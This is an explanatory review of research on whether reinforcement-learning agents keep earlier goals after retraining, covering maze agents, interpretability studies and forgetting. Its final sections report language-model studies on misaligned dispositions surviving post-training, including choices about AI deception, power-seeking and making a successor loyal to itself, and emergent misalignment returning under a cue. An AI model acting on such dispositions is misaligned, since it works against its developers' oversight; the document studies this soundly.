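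The reply also works in a looser sense, because the luck of individual runs tends to cancel out when Brown and Young average over many sequences. However, less of it cancels than you would expect from the number of agents, because the copies share their first stage. For example, only four of the twelve first-stage runs had a blue goal, so any estimate of how well a preference for blue survives depends on those four runs.

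An average also hides how much individual agents differ. The agents that chose between a red and a green line split about evenly, so their average suggests indifference even though some had clear preferences. Similarly, a moderately high average score for the first goal's features could mean that every agent keeps part of its old preference, or that half the agents keep nearly all of it and the rest keep none. Only repeated runs of the same sequence would distinguish these cases. The symmetries therefore support Brown and Young's general claim that early goals have some lasting effect, but they do not show which goal a particular sequence will produce.

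Luck cannot explain most of the agents' behaviour, because the latent policy gradients model predicts much of it without information about random seeds. After Brown and Young subtracted each agent's average score, the model's values accounted for about 70% of the remaining variation in Elo scores. The other 30% includes the effects of luck, measurement noise and flaws in the model.

Some of this remainder seems to come from preferences that are consistent within an agent but that the model cannot predict from the agent's training. Excluding episodes that ended at neither object, the model predicted the preferred object correctly 79% of the time, compared with 90% for Elo scores fitted to the agent's other choices. Luck during training would produce such preferences, but so would a systematic effect of training that the model misses.

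Luck probably has its largest effect when an agent chooses between its two goals, because both have brought it reward and their values are likely to be close. If changing the random seed typically shifted the gap between the goals by 100 Elo points, a predicted lead of 42 points would often reverse. Nobody has measured how large these shifts are in Brown and Young's mazes.

### Cheese, keys and cows

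An agent might not store a goal that it could keep or lose, even if the same training always produced the same behaviour. Three studies have looked inside game-playing agents for what directs them to one target instead of another. Only one, which used the game Craftax, retrained its agent on a new reward. None tested whether an agent chooses the old goal or the new one after two-stage training, so their results are only indirect evidence about that choice.

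In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. In tests with cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

The researchers tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated at some point. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the separation point to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps.

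The agent was drawn to cheese that looked close in the picture, even if the route to it was long. This is evidence for a local reflex, because an agent that planned the shortest route would respond to the number of steps, and a wall between it and the cheese would matter a great deal.

But the agent did have an internal signal for where the cheese was. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of values computed from the picture. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of them tracked the cheese's location. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the separation point changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%.

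Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values to a high number often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This did not work for every location, and moving the cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also contain information about where the cheese is. The agent's approach to cheese is therefore more than a fixed habit of movement, although whether it acts on this information depends on its surroundings.

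The second agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects up to three keys to open the locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis on this agent. During training, the locks forced it to collect the blue key first, then the green and then the red. The student then put the keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could go straight to any of them, but it still collected the blue key first in 93% of runs.

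A habit can therefore persist after the conditions that made it useful have gone. But this result concerns the order of targets within an episode, not the order of training stages. The agent had met all three keys in the same period of training, with blue always first.

The student could also redirect the agent by adding the same number to every value in a layer of the network. With an offset of 4.8, the agent collected the green key first in 94% of runs, and with an offset of −5.8 it collected the red key first in 52%. The layer normally has strongly negative values over areas the agent still has to visit, and these rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Raising all the values may therefore imitate a later point in the game, when the green key comes next. It is unclear why lowering them leads to the red key.

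The offsets push the network into states that do not occur in normal play, so they may not show how it usually picks a target. The student got better evidence from a gentler change, setting the values over part of the maze to zero, which is within their normal range. The agent then avoided that part whichever object was there, so the signal seems to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects. Most of the results come from one saved version of one agent, and other agents may work differently.

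The third study, *Searching for Goals*, used Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, fights monsters and makes tools. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, another account of the study, explains that many tasks in the game can only be done after others, and that different tasks use the same skills. The researchers thought this might encourage the agent to reason about distant goals.

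Linear probes, simple models that predict a piece of information from a network's internal values, could often identify which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. But probes that used only the agent's observations did equally well, because the situation usually made the best next action obvious. Changing the internal values in the directions the probes had learnt did not redirect the agent.

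The same problem affects the evidence from Heist, where probes identified the current target with up to 99.3% accuracy. The keys still in the maze reveal which target comes next, so a probe could succeed by detecting them. The Craftax result does not prove that the agent lacks goals, since the agent could represent them in a form that linear probes cannot read.

The researchers had more success editing the agent's weights. They retrained copies of the agent for 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. They then transferred the weights that had changed most in each copy to the original agent. Replacing 500 to 50,000 of the original's roughly 5 million weights was enough for it to do as well as the retrained copy on the new reward.

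The number is small partly because the researchers heavily penalised changes to the weights during retraining, which encourages training to concentrate changes on a few of them. Brown and Young's second stage had no such penalty, so it may have changed far more of the network.

*Searching for Goals* interprets the agent's behaviour as reflexes tied to specific goals, with no long-range reasoning that could serve any goal. On this reading, retraining on cows strengthens the responses that lead to killing cows. The relevant responses probably existed before retraining, because most of the new rewards were for things that the original game already rewarded the first time the agent did them. But the researchers consider their evidence inconclusive on whether the weights contain goals.

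If a second stage of training mainly changes the relative strength of reflexes, the first goal's reflexes could survive it and reappear when something triggers them. The old behaviour would then persist even though the agent had no stored goal. The Craftax study does not show that this happens, because it measured the agent's performance on the new reward, not how much of its old behaviour remained.

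### Why reflexes can look like consistent preferences

One objection to the whole view is that Brown and Young's agents choose too consistently across hundreds of pairs for chance to be responsible. If an agent moved erratically in each maze, its choices in some pairs would not predict its choices in others. This consistency rules out noise as the main cause of an agent's behaviour during testing, but not luck during training, because a lucky or unlucky start can give an agent a preference that it then follows reliably.

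Preferences can be orderly within each agent and still vary arbitrarily from one agent to the next. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained reliably chose the red line and others the green, although only their seeds differed. One agent's choices formed a cycle, with cyan ahead of yellow, yellow ahead of purple and purple ahead of cyan, but the differences were so small that the researchers considered the cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact.

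Reflexes can also produce consistent choices. Suppose each object's pull on the agent equals a fixed strength minus its distance in cells, and the agent goes to the object with the greater pull. The red diamond's strength is 6, the blue ring's is 4 and the black plus's is 2. Each object is equally likely to be anywhere from one to eight cells away, and the agent breaks ties at random.

The agent then chooses the diamond over the ring whenever the diamond is less than two cells further away. Across the 64 combinations of distances, it chooses the diamond 72% of the time. It chooses the ring over the plus equally often. In Elo terms, each lead is about 163 points, so the diamond should lead the plus by 326 points and be chosen about 87% of the time. Applying the rule directly gives 87.5%.

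Elo scores would therefore describe this agent almost perfectly, although it makes no plans and has no record of which goal is current. The strength of each goal could also come from two stages of training, with the first goal's strength lasting through the second. The scores would then show persistence, even though the agent would still go to its second goal whenever that object was close enough.

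A planner that is penalised for every move should also favour nearer objects, so a preference for them would not by itself reveal a reflex. The cheese study suggests a better test. An experimenter could place the first goal just behind a wall, so that it looks close but takes many moves to reach, and the second a few moves away along an open path. An agent guided by what looks close would tend to head for the first goal, while one that planned its route would tend to choose the second because it takes fewer moves to reach.

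## What decides whether the earlier goal survives

Brown and Young's clearest evidence comes from agents trained under nearly the same conditions in the second stage. The first goal never appeared in that stage, training lasted 3 million moves, and nothing in the algorithm kept the agents close to their earlier behaviour. The competing views predict different results when these conditions change, so varying them one at a time would test the views better than training more agents under the same conditions.

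### When the first goal stays in the maze

If the first goal is absent from the second stage, the agent loses no reward by following a mixed policy that prioritises that goal. Suppose instead that every second-stage maze contains a red cross, which brings a reward, and a blue diamond, which no longer does. An agent that visits the diamond on its way to the cross wastes about five moves on average and loses about 0.5 in reward per episode. Training then favours policies that skip the diamond.

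The two-object test is also no longer out of distribution, because it repeats the training situation. On any of the four views, the agent should choose the cross after enough training. The views still give different predictions about how the agent will treat a diamond on its own, or other objects that share a feature with the diamond.

Latent policy gradients handles an unrewarded object by adding a term to the update. Let $\pi_g$ be the probability that the simulated agent reaches the goal and $\pi_d$ the probability that it reaches the distractor. The update is then

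$$\nabla_w J = c\left[(1-\pi_g)\,S^T\phi_g - \pi_d\,S^T\phi_d\right], \qquad c = \pi_g\left(1 + \tau \ln\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets raises the value of the goal's features, and it is larger the more often the agent misses the goal. The second term lowers the value of the distractor's features in proportion to how often the agent goes there, so its effect shrinks as the agent learns to stay away. The factor $c$ reaches zero when the agent gets to the goal in about 81% of episodes. Training without a distractor stops at the same success rate, but here the agent has to reach it while the distractor competes with the goal.

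In the earlier example of the blue diamond and the red cross, the diamond starts the second stage with a value of 1.43 and the cross with −0.17. With both in the maze, the simulated agent reaches the diamond in 69.4% of episodes and the cross in 14.0%. Given the similarities in the published matrix, the cross's value rises in proportion to 0.860 × 12.570 + 0.694 × 1.042, or about 11.53. The diamond's falls in proportion to 0.860 × 1.042 + 0.694 × 8.838, or about 7.03. So for each unit the cross gains, the diamond's value falls by about 0.61. If the diamond is absent, its value falls by only 1.042/12.570, or about 0.08, per unit.

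The table continues this calculation to the end of the second stage and includes the same calculation for a red diamond followed by a red cross. Like the earlier worked examples, these calculations apply Brown and Young's formula and are not results they report.

| | Blue diamond absent | Blue diamond present | Red diamond absent | Red diamond present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal's final value | 1.30 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
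| Red cross's final value | 1.43 | 2.22 | 1.43 | 2.63 |
| First goal reached first | 41% | 10% | 51% | 13% |
| Red cross reached first | 47% | 81% | 40% | 81% |
| First goal reached when alone | 79% | 54% | 84% | 70% |

The calculation assumes the values change in very small steps. Brown and Young's published algorithm takes much larger steps, which would leave the blue diamond's value at about −0.3 instead of 0.17. The simulated agent would then choose the blue diamond over the cross in about 8% of episodes and reach a lone blue diamond in about 42%.

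When the red diamond is absent, it gains 0.29 for each unit that the red cross gains, because both are red. This effect of similarity reverses when the diamond is present and unrewarded, and the diamond initially loses 0.35 for each unit the cross gains.

Almost all of the loss is in the agent's attraction to the first goal's shape, the diamond. During the second stage, the pull towards the red cross and the push away from the red diamond largely cancel for the colour they share, so red rises only from 0.80 to 0.89, while the diamond shape drops from 0.63 to −0.06. The cross shape ends at 1.74, compared with 0.36 when the red diamond is absent, so inhibition disappears too. This simulated agent has clearly abandoned its first goal for the second, but it would still go to a red ring more readily than to a black one.

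The evidence from real agents is indirect. Brown and Young's comparisons for persistence, inhibition and order use only agents trained without distractors. Other two-stage agents were trained with distractors, and if any of them had its first goal as the distractor in the second stage, part of the data for a direct comparison already exists.

The model predicts the behaviour of agents with distractors fairly well. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents without distractors, it reduced the mismatch for agents with distractors by 58% relative to uniform guessing. The version that uses only the last stage reduced it by 48%. The gap between the two versions was much larger when they predicted two-stage agents from one-stage ones. The smaller gap for agents with distractors would make sense if distractors reduced the influence of earlier training. But some of these agents had only one stage,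 for which the two versions should do about equally well, so the comparison is a weak test.

A direct experiment would copy each one-stage agent three times and train all the copies on the same second goal. The first copy would train with no distractor, the second with its old goal as the distractor, and the third with an unrelated object. The third copy is a necessary control because any distractor teaches an agent to tell objects apart. Experimenters could also vary how many second-stage mazes contain the old goal. Occasional encounters might be enough to correct an agent, since a small share of distinguishing levels corrected the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid worlds.

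Psychologists call the animal version of this procedure extinction. An animal that has learnt that a tone signals food gradually stops responding to it when no food follows. Ivan Pavlov found that the response partly returns after a rest, and Mark Bouton and others showed that it can return when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. The animal seems to learn that the tone no longer signals food in certain circumstances, and keeps much of what it first learnt. A maze agent might likewise learn to ignore blue diamonds only when a red cross is in view. Tests with a lone diamond would detect this, because the agent would go to it much more often than you would expect from its choices between the two objects.

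### How similar the goals are

The similarity view predicts which goal gains from the second stage of training, but most experiments on similarity measure only how much performance an agent loses. The closest study in reinforcement learning, Graham's, found no independent effect of similarity, but because of its method, we can infer little from that result about competing goals.

Graham made each task from a map of connected nodes. The program scattered points on a plane, divided the plane into cells around them, and used the corners of the cells as nodes and their borders as paths. Shifting the inner points produced a second map, which resembled the first less the further the points moved. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation. After the agent trained on the first map, Graham compared the number of steps it needed there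 before and after it trained on the second.

The goal was the rightmost node in every map, so the second stage changed only the route to it. The agent therefore could not develop a preference between two goals.

Two of the measurements may also have hidden a real effect. Graham defined forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that found a shorter route after the second task would count as having forgotten. The similarity measure used the positions of the nodes and the areas of the cells, although the agent responded only to which nodes were connected. If the nodes moved but their connections stayed the same, the two maps would score as different even though the agent faced the same task.

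Whether the earlier goal survives also depends on the agent's lookup table, which has a separate entry for each turn at each node. Training on the second map changes an entry only if the agent makes that turn there, and the change is harmful only if the two maps require different turns at that node. Two maps that are almost identical could still conflict at the one junction on the short route, while two very different maps might conflict only at junctions the agent rarely visits. This could account for some of the large variation that Graham observed between trials.

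An agent that used a table instead of a neural network would behave even more differently in Brown and Young's mazes. The table would have one entry for each picture and action, so training on pictures of red crosses would not change the entries for blue diamonds, and the agent would forget nothing. It would also have no preference in the two-object test, because the table would have no trained entries for a picture with both objects. A neural network processes the new picture with the same weights as the old ones, so earlier training can influence choices the agent has never faced.

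Evidence from networks is more relevant, though it comes from supervised learning. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, a network called the student trains to reproduce the answers of a fixed network called the teacher. Switching teachers changes the task, and because the researchers construct both teachers, they know exactly how similar the tasks are. When the tasks relied on similar features, the student forgot most at intermediate task similarity. The two kinds of similarity studied were also related in complex ways to how fast forgetting began, how far it went at its worst and how much remained in the long run, so a single measurement at the end of training could miss much of this.

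Under the model, the first goal has an advantage when the two goals share one feature, but no general advantage when they share none. A first test of this could count the agents' direct choices between their two goals in Brown and Young's existing data, without any new training. If overwriting dominates, agents should choose the second goal more often whether or not the goals share a feature.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* showed that the random seed alone can change an agent's preference, so a more precise experiment would need repeated runs. If the gap between two goals has a standard deviation of 100 Elo points across seeds, the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $100/\sqrt{n}$. The red diamond's predicted lead of 42 points over the red cross would then be twice the standard error after about 23 runs, and the blue diamond's predicted deficit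 of 23 points after about 76. Each run would have to start from new random weights, not from a copy of an existing agent.

### How long the second stage lasts

Under latent policy gradients, the earlier goal can survive however long the second stage of training lasts. Once the second goal reaches its target value, the update is zero, so the first goal's value stops changing. It would be the same after 30 million moves as after 3 million.

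A real network's weights keep shifting slightly even after the agent has mastered its task, because PPO estimates each update from a small batch of moves. Training corrects shifts that make the agent worse at reaching red crosses. Shifts that weaken its response to blue diamonds go uncorrected because the agent never sees blue diamonds during this stage, so they could build up if the stage is long.

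The maze agents' rapid recovery after most changes of goal suggests that any such drift is slow. Their preference for the first goal's features lasted through the second stage, while they spent much of it practising something they could already do. But one measurement at 3 million moves is not enough to tell a stable preference from a slowly declining one. If an agent lost 10% of its remaining earlier feature values every 3 million moves, the loss would be easy to overlook at the end of a normal stage, yet only 35% of the original values would remain after 30 million. The total loss would reach 19% after about 6 million moves, and in the earlier calculation a loss of that size before the second stage was enough to remove the red diamond's lead.

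Brown and Young suggest that salience and earlier values might become less important with far more training, and they cite research in which extended training changed how networks generalise. In one of these studies, Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic-like puzzles. The networks first learnt only the examples they were given and began to solve new ones much later, an effect known as grokking.

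The comparison is imperfect because the new puzzles followed the same rule as the old ones and so had correct answers, whereas the second-stage reward doesn't determine a correct answer for a maze with both a diamond and a cross. Longer training might favour simpler policies, but it isn't obvious that the simplest policy would pursue the second goal over the first. In mazes with only one object, "go to the object" works perfectly. An agent that drifted towards this policy would become indifferent between its two goals, which none of the four views predicts.

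Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, would probably make the agent lose the earlier goal faster. Training on the second task would restore the weights that task needs, while those that served only the first would keep shrinking. Brown and Young's published settings do not include weight decay, so developers who use it may see the earlier goal persist less than it did in these mazes.

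To measure the effect of duration, experimenters could extend the second stage to 30 million moves and run the two-object tests on copies saved along the way. They would also need control agents trained for equally long but with a different first goal. Both groups should come to value the first goal's features equally if later training eventually overwrites earlier training, but a gap should remain after the curves level off if early goals persist.

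### Penalties for leaving the earlier policy

Developers can also discourage an agent from changing. A common way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for any difference between the current policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the end of the previous stage:

$$\text{objective} = \text{expected return} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given difference. The penalty always compares the agent with the same fixed reference, whereas the reference for PPO's own limit moves with the agent. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, the penalty applies to behaviour, so the weights are free to change if the agent's actions stay the same.

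In 2024, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues showed how much such methods can help when developers adapt a trained agent to a new task. An agent may already play the later parts of a game well, but if its new training starts with the early parts, those updates can damage its later-game skills before it reaches the parts that need them. Standard methods for retaining knowledge reduced this damage. In the dungeon game NetHack, they helped raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000 in one widely used scenario.

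Work from 2025 supports the idea behind the penalty. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared ways of adapting trained models and found that the KL divergence from the original policy, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original policy even without an explicit penalty.

Both studies measured performance, and what affects performance may not affect which goal an agent chooses. The old skills were still useful in NetHack. The maze result depends heavily on which pictures developers use to compare the two policies.

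Suppose the penalty's comparison uses the current mazes, which contain only a red cross. In the latent model, the penalty changes the cross's target from $1/\tau$ to $(1 + \beta v_0)/(\tau + \beta)$, where $v_0$ is the cross's value when the second stage begins. With $v_0$ at −0.17 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the target falls from 1.43 to 0.76. The blue diamond ends at 1.36, only slightly above the 1.30 it would reach without the penalty. The simulated agent now reaches the diamond first in about 55% of episodes and the cross first in about 31%. It favors the diamond mainly because the penalty has held down the cross's value, which also reduces how often the agent reaches a lone cross, from 81% to 68%.

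If developers instead keep some old mazes, they can apply the penalty to the agent's response to blue diamonds. A strong penalty would keep the diamond's value at 1.43 while the cross rose to the same value. The agent would be equally good at reaching either object alone, and when both were present it would choose each in about 45% of episodes. By the usual measures, the agent would have forgotten nothing, but it would not prefer its first goal to its second.

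Nobody has tested these predictions in the mazes.

### What relearning can reveal

An agent that ignores its first goal may still retain some of what it learned about it. Hermann Ebbinghaus found in 1885 that he could relearn lists of syllables in fewer repetitions than he had first needed, even when he could no longer recite them. Psychologists call the difference savings. Experimenters can run the same test on a maze agent by rewarding the blue diamond again after the second stage and counting how many moves the agent needs before it reaches the diamond reliably.

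An agent can retain part of what it learnt about an earlier goal even when its behaviour doesn't show it. Suppose an agent's response to diamonds is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is how strongly the network detects diamonds and $b$ is how strongly the detected shape attracts the agent. Training on diamonds minimises the loss $(ab - 1)^2$, which pushes the response towards 1. One agent has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ because its second stage of training removed the attraction but left the detector. Another agent, which never trained on diamonds, has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$. Both have a response of exactly zero, so no two-object test could tell them apart.

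With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises $b$ to 0.4 in the agent with the working detector, and its response rises to 0.8. In the other agent, it raises $b$ to only 0.02, and the response becomes 0.002. A leftover detector like this would fit the distinction between features and read-out in the teacher-student research, since the features would have survived a change in the read-out.

The model in Latent policy gradients cannot represent a hidden goal of this kind. The speed at which an agent relearns an object depends only on the object's current value and on fixed similarities that all agents share. Two agents that respond equally to a blue diamond should therefore relearn it equally fast, whatever their training histories. If agents that once trained on the diamond relearn it faster than others with the same measured preference, their networks have kept something that the ten feature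 values do not capture.

Fast relearning has other possible causes. Any trained maze agent can already navigate. Manenti and Iannelli's pretrained agent learnt a new location faster than an untrained one, although it had never earned a reward there. The control agents should therefore have had two training stages of the same length, with a different first goal. Switching an agent's goal may also be easy in general. In the Craftax study, replacing a small share of the weights was enough.

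Experimenters could check for this by also training copies of each agent on a green circle, which shares no colour or shape with any training goal. If the agents that once trained on the blue diamond learn both the diamond and the circle faster than the controls, they are probably quicker learners in general. If they learn only the diamond faster, that would be evidence that part of the first goal survived. The test would be most useful for agents that met the diamond as an unrewarded distractor, because their behaviour in the two-object test would show the least sign of a surviving goal.

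## Whether the maze findings hold for other agents and for language models

Any agent that never meets its first goal again in training gets no reward signal about how to treat it. How the agent acts when the goal reappears may depend on how it learns and what its earlier training covered. Brown and Young used one convolutional network, one algorithm and one family of mazes, with at most two stages of training, and they acknowledge all these limits.

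### Other networks, algorithms and tasks

The ranking of features is probably the finding most likely to change in other agents. The maze agents' preference for shape over colour may come from their convolutional filters. An agent that received each object's colour and shape as separate codes would have no such filters and might favour colour.

Brown and Young describe latent policy gradients as independent of the architecture, but a new network would need a new similarity matrix, which could reverse some predictions. In the published matrix, the blue diamond and the red cross have a total similarity of −1.042, so the model predicts that the agent keeps the later goal. If another network treated diamonds and crosses as slightly alike, with an entry of 0.5 instead of −0.792, the total would be 0.25 and the model would predict that the agent keeps the earlier goal.

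Using a different algorithm, such as DQN, could also change the result. DQN estimates the return from each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With Brown and Young's discount of 5% per move, an object that the agent reaches on its sixth move is worth about 0.32, whether it is a red diamond in the first stage or a blue cross in the second. A DQN agent with accurate estimates from both stages would therefore value the two objects about equally at the same distance, and should go to the nearer one. But because DQN favours the highest estimate however small its lead, a slight drift in the old estimates could produce a strong preference when the distances are equal. Inhibition should still occur, because DQN learns from the gap between predicted and actual returns, much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does.

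Longer training sequences could reorder earlier goals. Suppose an agent trains on a blue diamond, a red cross and then a black ring. In the simplified calculation with latent variables that start at zero, the blue diamond trails the red cross by about 23 Elo points after two stages. The black ring is slightly similar to the blue diamond (0.666) and dissimilar to the red cross (−0.822), so training on it raises the diamond to 1.41 and lowers the cross to 1.29. The diamond then leads the cross by about 20 points, although neither object appeared in the third stage. The calculation leaves out forgetting, and in a real network each extra stage would give the agent more time to forget the diamond.

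Some goals cannot be expressed as a sum of feature values. Suppose an agent earns a reward for red diamonds and blue crosses but not for red crosses or blue diamonds. If an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, the two rewarded objects have the same total value as the two unrewarded ones, because each pair contains red, blue, diamond and cross once. No set of feature values can therefore put both rewarded objects above both unrewarded ones. A neural network could learn this goal, but the main version of latent policy gradients could not represent it, because it adds up the values of features. Another version, which gives combinations of features their own values, could represent it. Even in Brown and Young's mazes, that version fitted better than the one with neither combinations nor links between features.

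The mazes also make it easy for the agent to keep the first goal, because both goals require the same navigation skill. If they required different skills, as the parking manoeuvres did, the agent would probably end up pursuing the second goal more often. In a world where the agent could collect both objects, reaching one first might show only the order in which it prefers to visit them.

### Early dispositions in language models

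Brown and Young ultimately want to understand how training in several stages shapes the values of advanced AI systems. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a common pattern that starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

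Language models can be trained in more stages than the maze agents were. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three focus on mathematics, puzzles and code, and a short final stage trains chat behaviour and style. This order protects the chat behaviour if late stages overwrite early ones, but if early dispositions persist, the assistant may keep tendencies from the long training on puzzles and code.

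Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether dispositions from pretraining survive post-training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

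They then asked 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect spread to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

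| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. The ordinary model and the model trained on text about aligned AI still differed afterwards. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the questions with related documents, compared with 9% for the other model.

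This result is persistence in Brown and Young's sense, because the models had different early training and the same later training. The effect probably persisted partly because post-training had little to do with the questions. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, whereas the questions concerned deception and power-seeking by AI systems. Tice and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why misalignment rose slightly after post-training in the model trained on text about aligned AI.

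The model trained on text about misaligned AI was the most misaligned before post-training, but less misaligned than the ordinary model afterwards. Neither overwriting nor simple persistence predicts this result. Tice and colleagues suggest that extra exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

When the researchers added documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of cases after post-training, compared with 13.2% when such documents appeared throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so text seen late in training seems to have had more effect per token. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each model only once, used multiple-choice questions and included no reinforcement learning stage.

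### Dispositions that return in some contexts

A disposition can also seem to disappear and then return when a prompt resembles the training that produced it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made the models give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

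After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to the eight test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. Adding this prompt is somewhat like putting the first goal back in the maze, because it restores a cue from the first stage that was missing from the second.

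The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs, so 0.41% amounts to about ten answers in 2,400. They found no misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o, and they obtained consistent results with a different set of benign examples and with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The second stage therefore removed most, but not all, of the first stage's effect on these questions.

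Much more of the behaviour remained when the two kinds of data were mixed. When insecure code made up 20% of a single training set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions asked with the coding prompt. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The benign examples were conversations, not secure code, so the model could fit all the data by behaving differently in the two contexts. The experiments used different amounts and proportions of data, so they do not measure the effect of order exactly, but they suggest that a later benign stage can remove more of the behaviour than benign examples mixed in from the start.

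### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Language models can go through both SFT and reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how well the two methods preserve earlier abilities. The study trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can, trying dozens of settings for each method. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially.

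Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers (on-policy data). On the science task, a model trained only on its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on a fixed set of good and bad answers forgot roughly as much as one trained with SFT. Learning from mistakes therefore did not explain GRPO's advantage.

A small example shows why on-policy training tends to change a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C both earn the reward. Keeping only the rewarded answers and rescaling gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is ln 2.5, about 0.92, which is the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If SFT used examples that all gave answer C, the divergence would be ln 10, about 2.30.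 Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a success-or-failure reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence.

This divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose its labels to minimise the divergence. The choice of training data can therefore matter more than the type of algorithm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a related point about a theoretical comparison between an objective fitted only to new data and one fitted to a mixture that included old behaviour.

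Divergence from the earlier policy does not determine which goal a maze agent keeps. In the second-stage mazes, a mixed policy behaves the same as one that ignores the first goal, so both diverge from the earlier policy by the same amount.

Later studies partly confirm the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two on science questions, using the same 3-billion-weight model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's existing circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations, but learnt the new task more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learnt a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and much more when they learnt by SFT. It attributes this stability to the combination of a large pretrained model, on-policy learning and LoRA,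 a method that trains a small set of added weights. This may help explain why the networks in Nolle and colleagues' parking study forgot so severely under PPO, which is also on-policy. Those networks were small and had no broad pretraining.

But reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting in pretrained models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that earlier studies used tasks that were too similar, or old enough that the models had probably seen related data in pretraining. Its benchmark has five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models forgot earlier tasks under both reinforcement learning and SFT, and a KL penalty measured on the current task did not prevent it.

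The paper proves a bound that shows where the penalty would need to apply. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy after the old task and $\pi$ is the current one, their average rewards on the old task, $\eta$, satisfy

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \eta(\pi)| \leq B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence per token on old-task questions. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of at most 100 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0002, the average reward on the old task can change by at most 0.1. Small changes on new-task questions don't guarantee a small change in old-task reward unless the two tasks are close.

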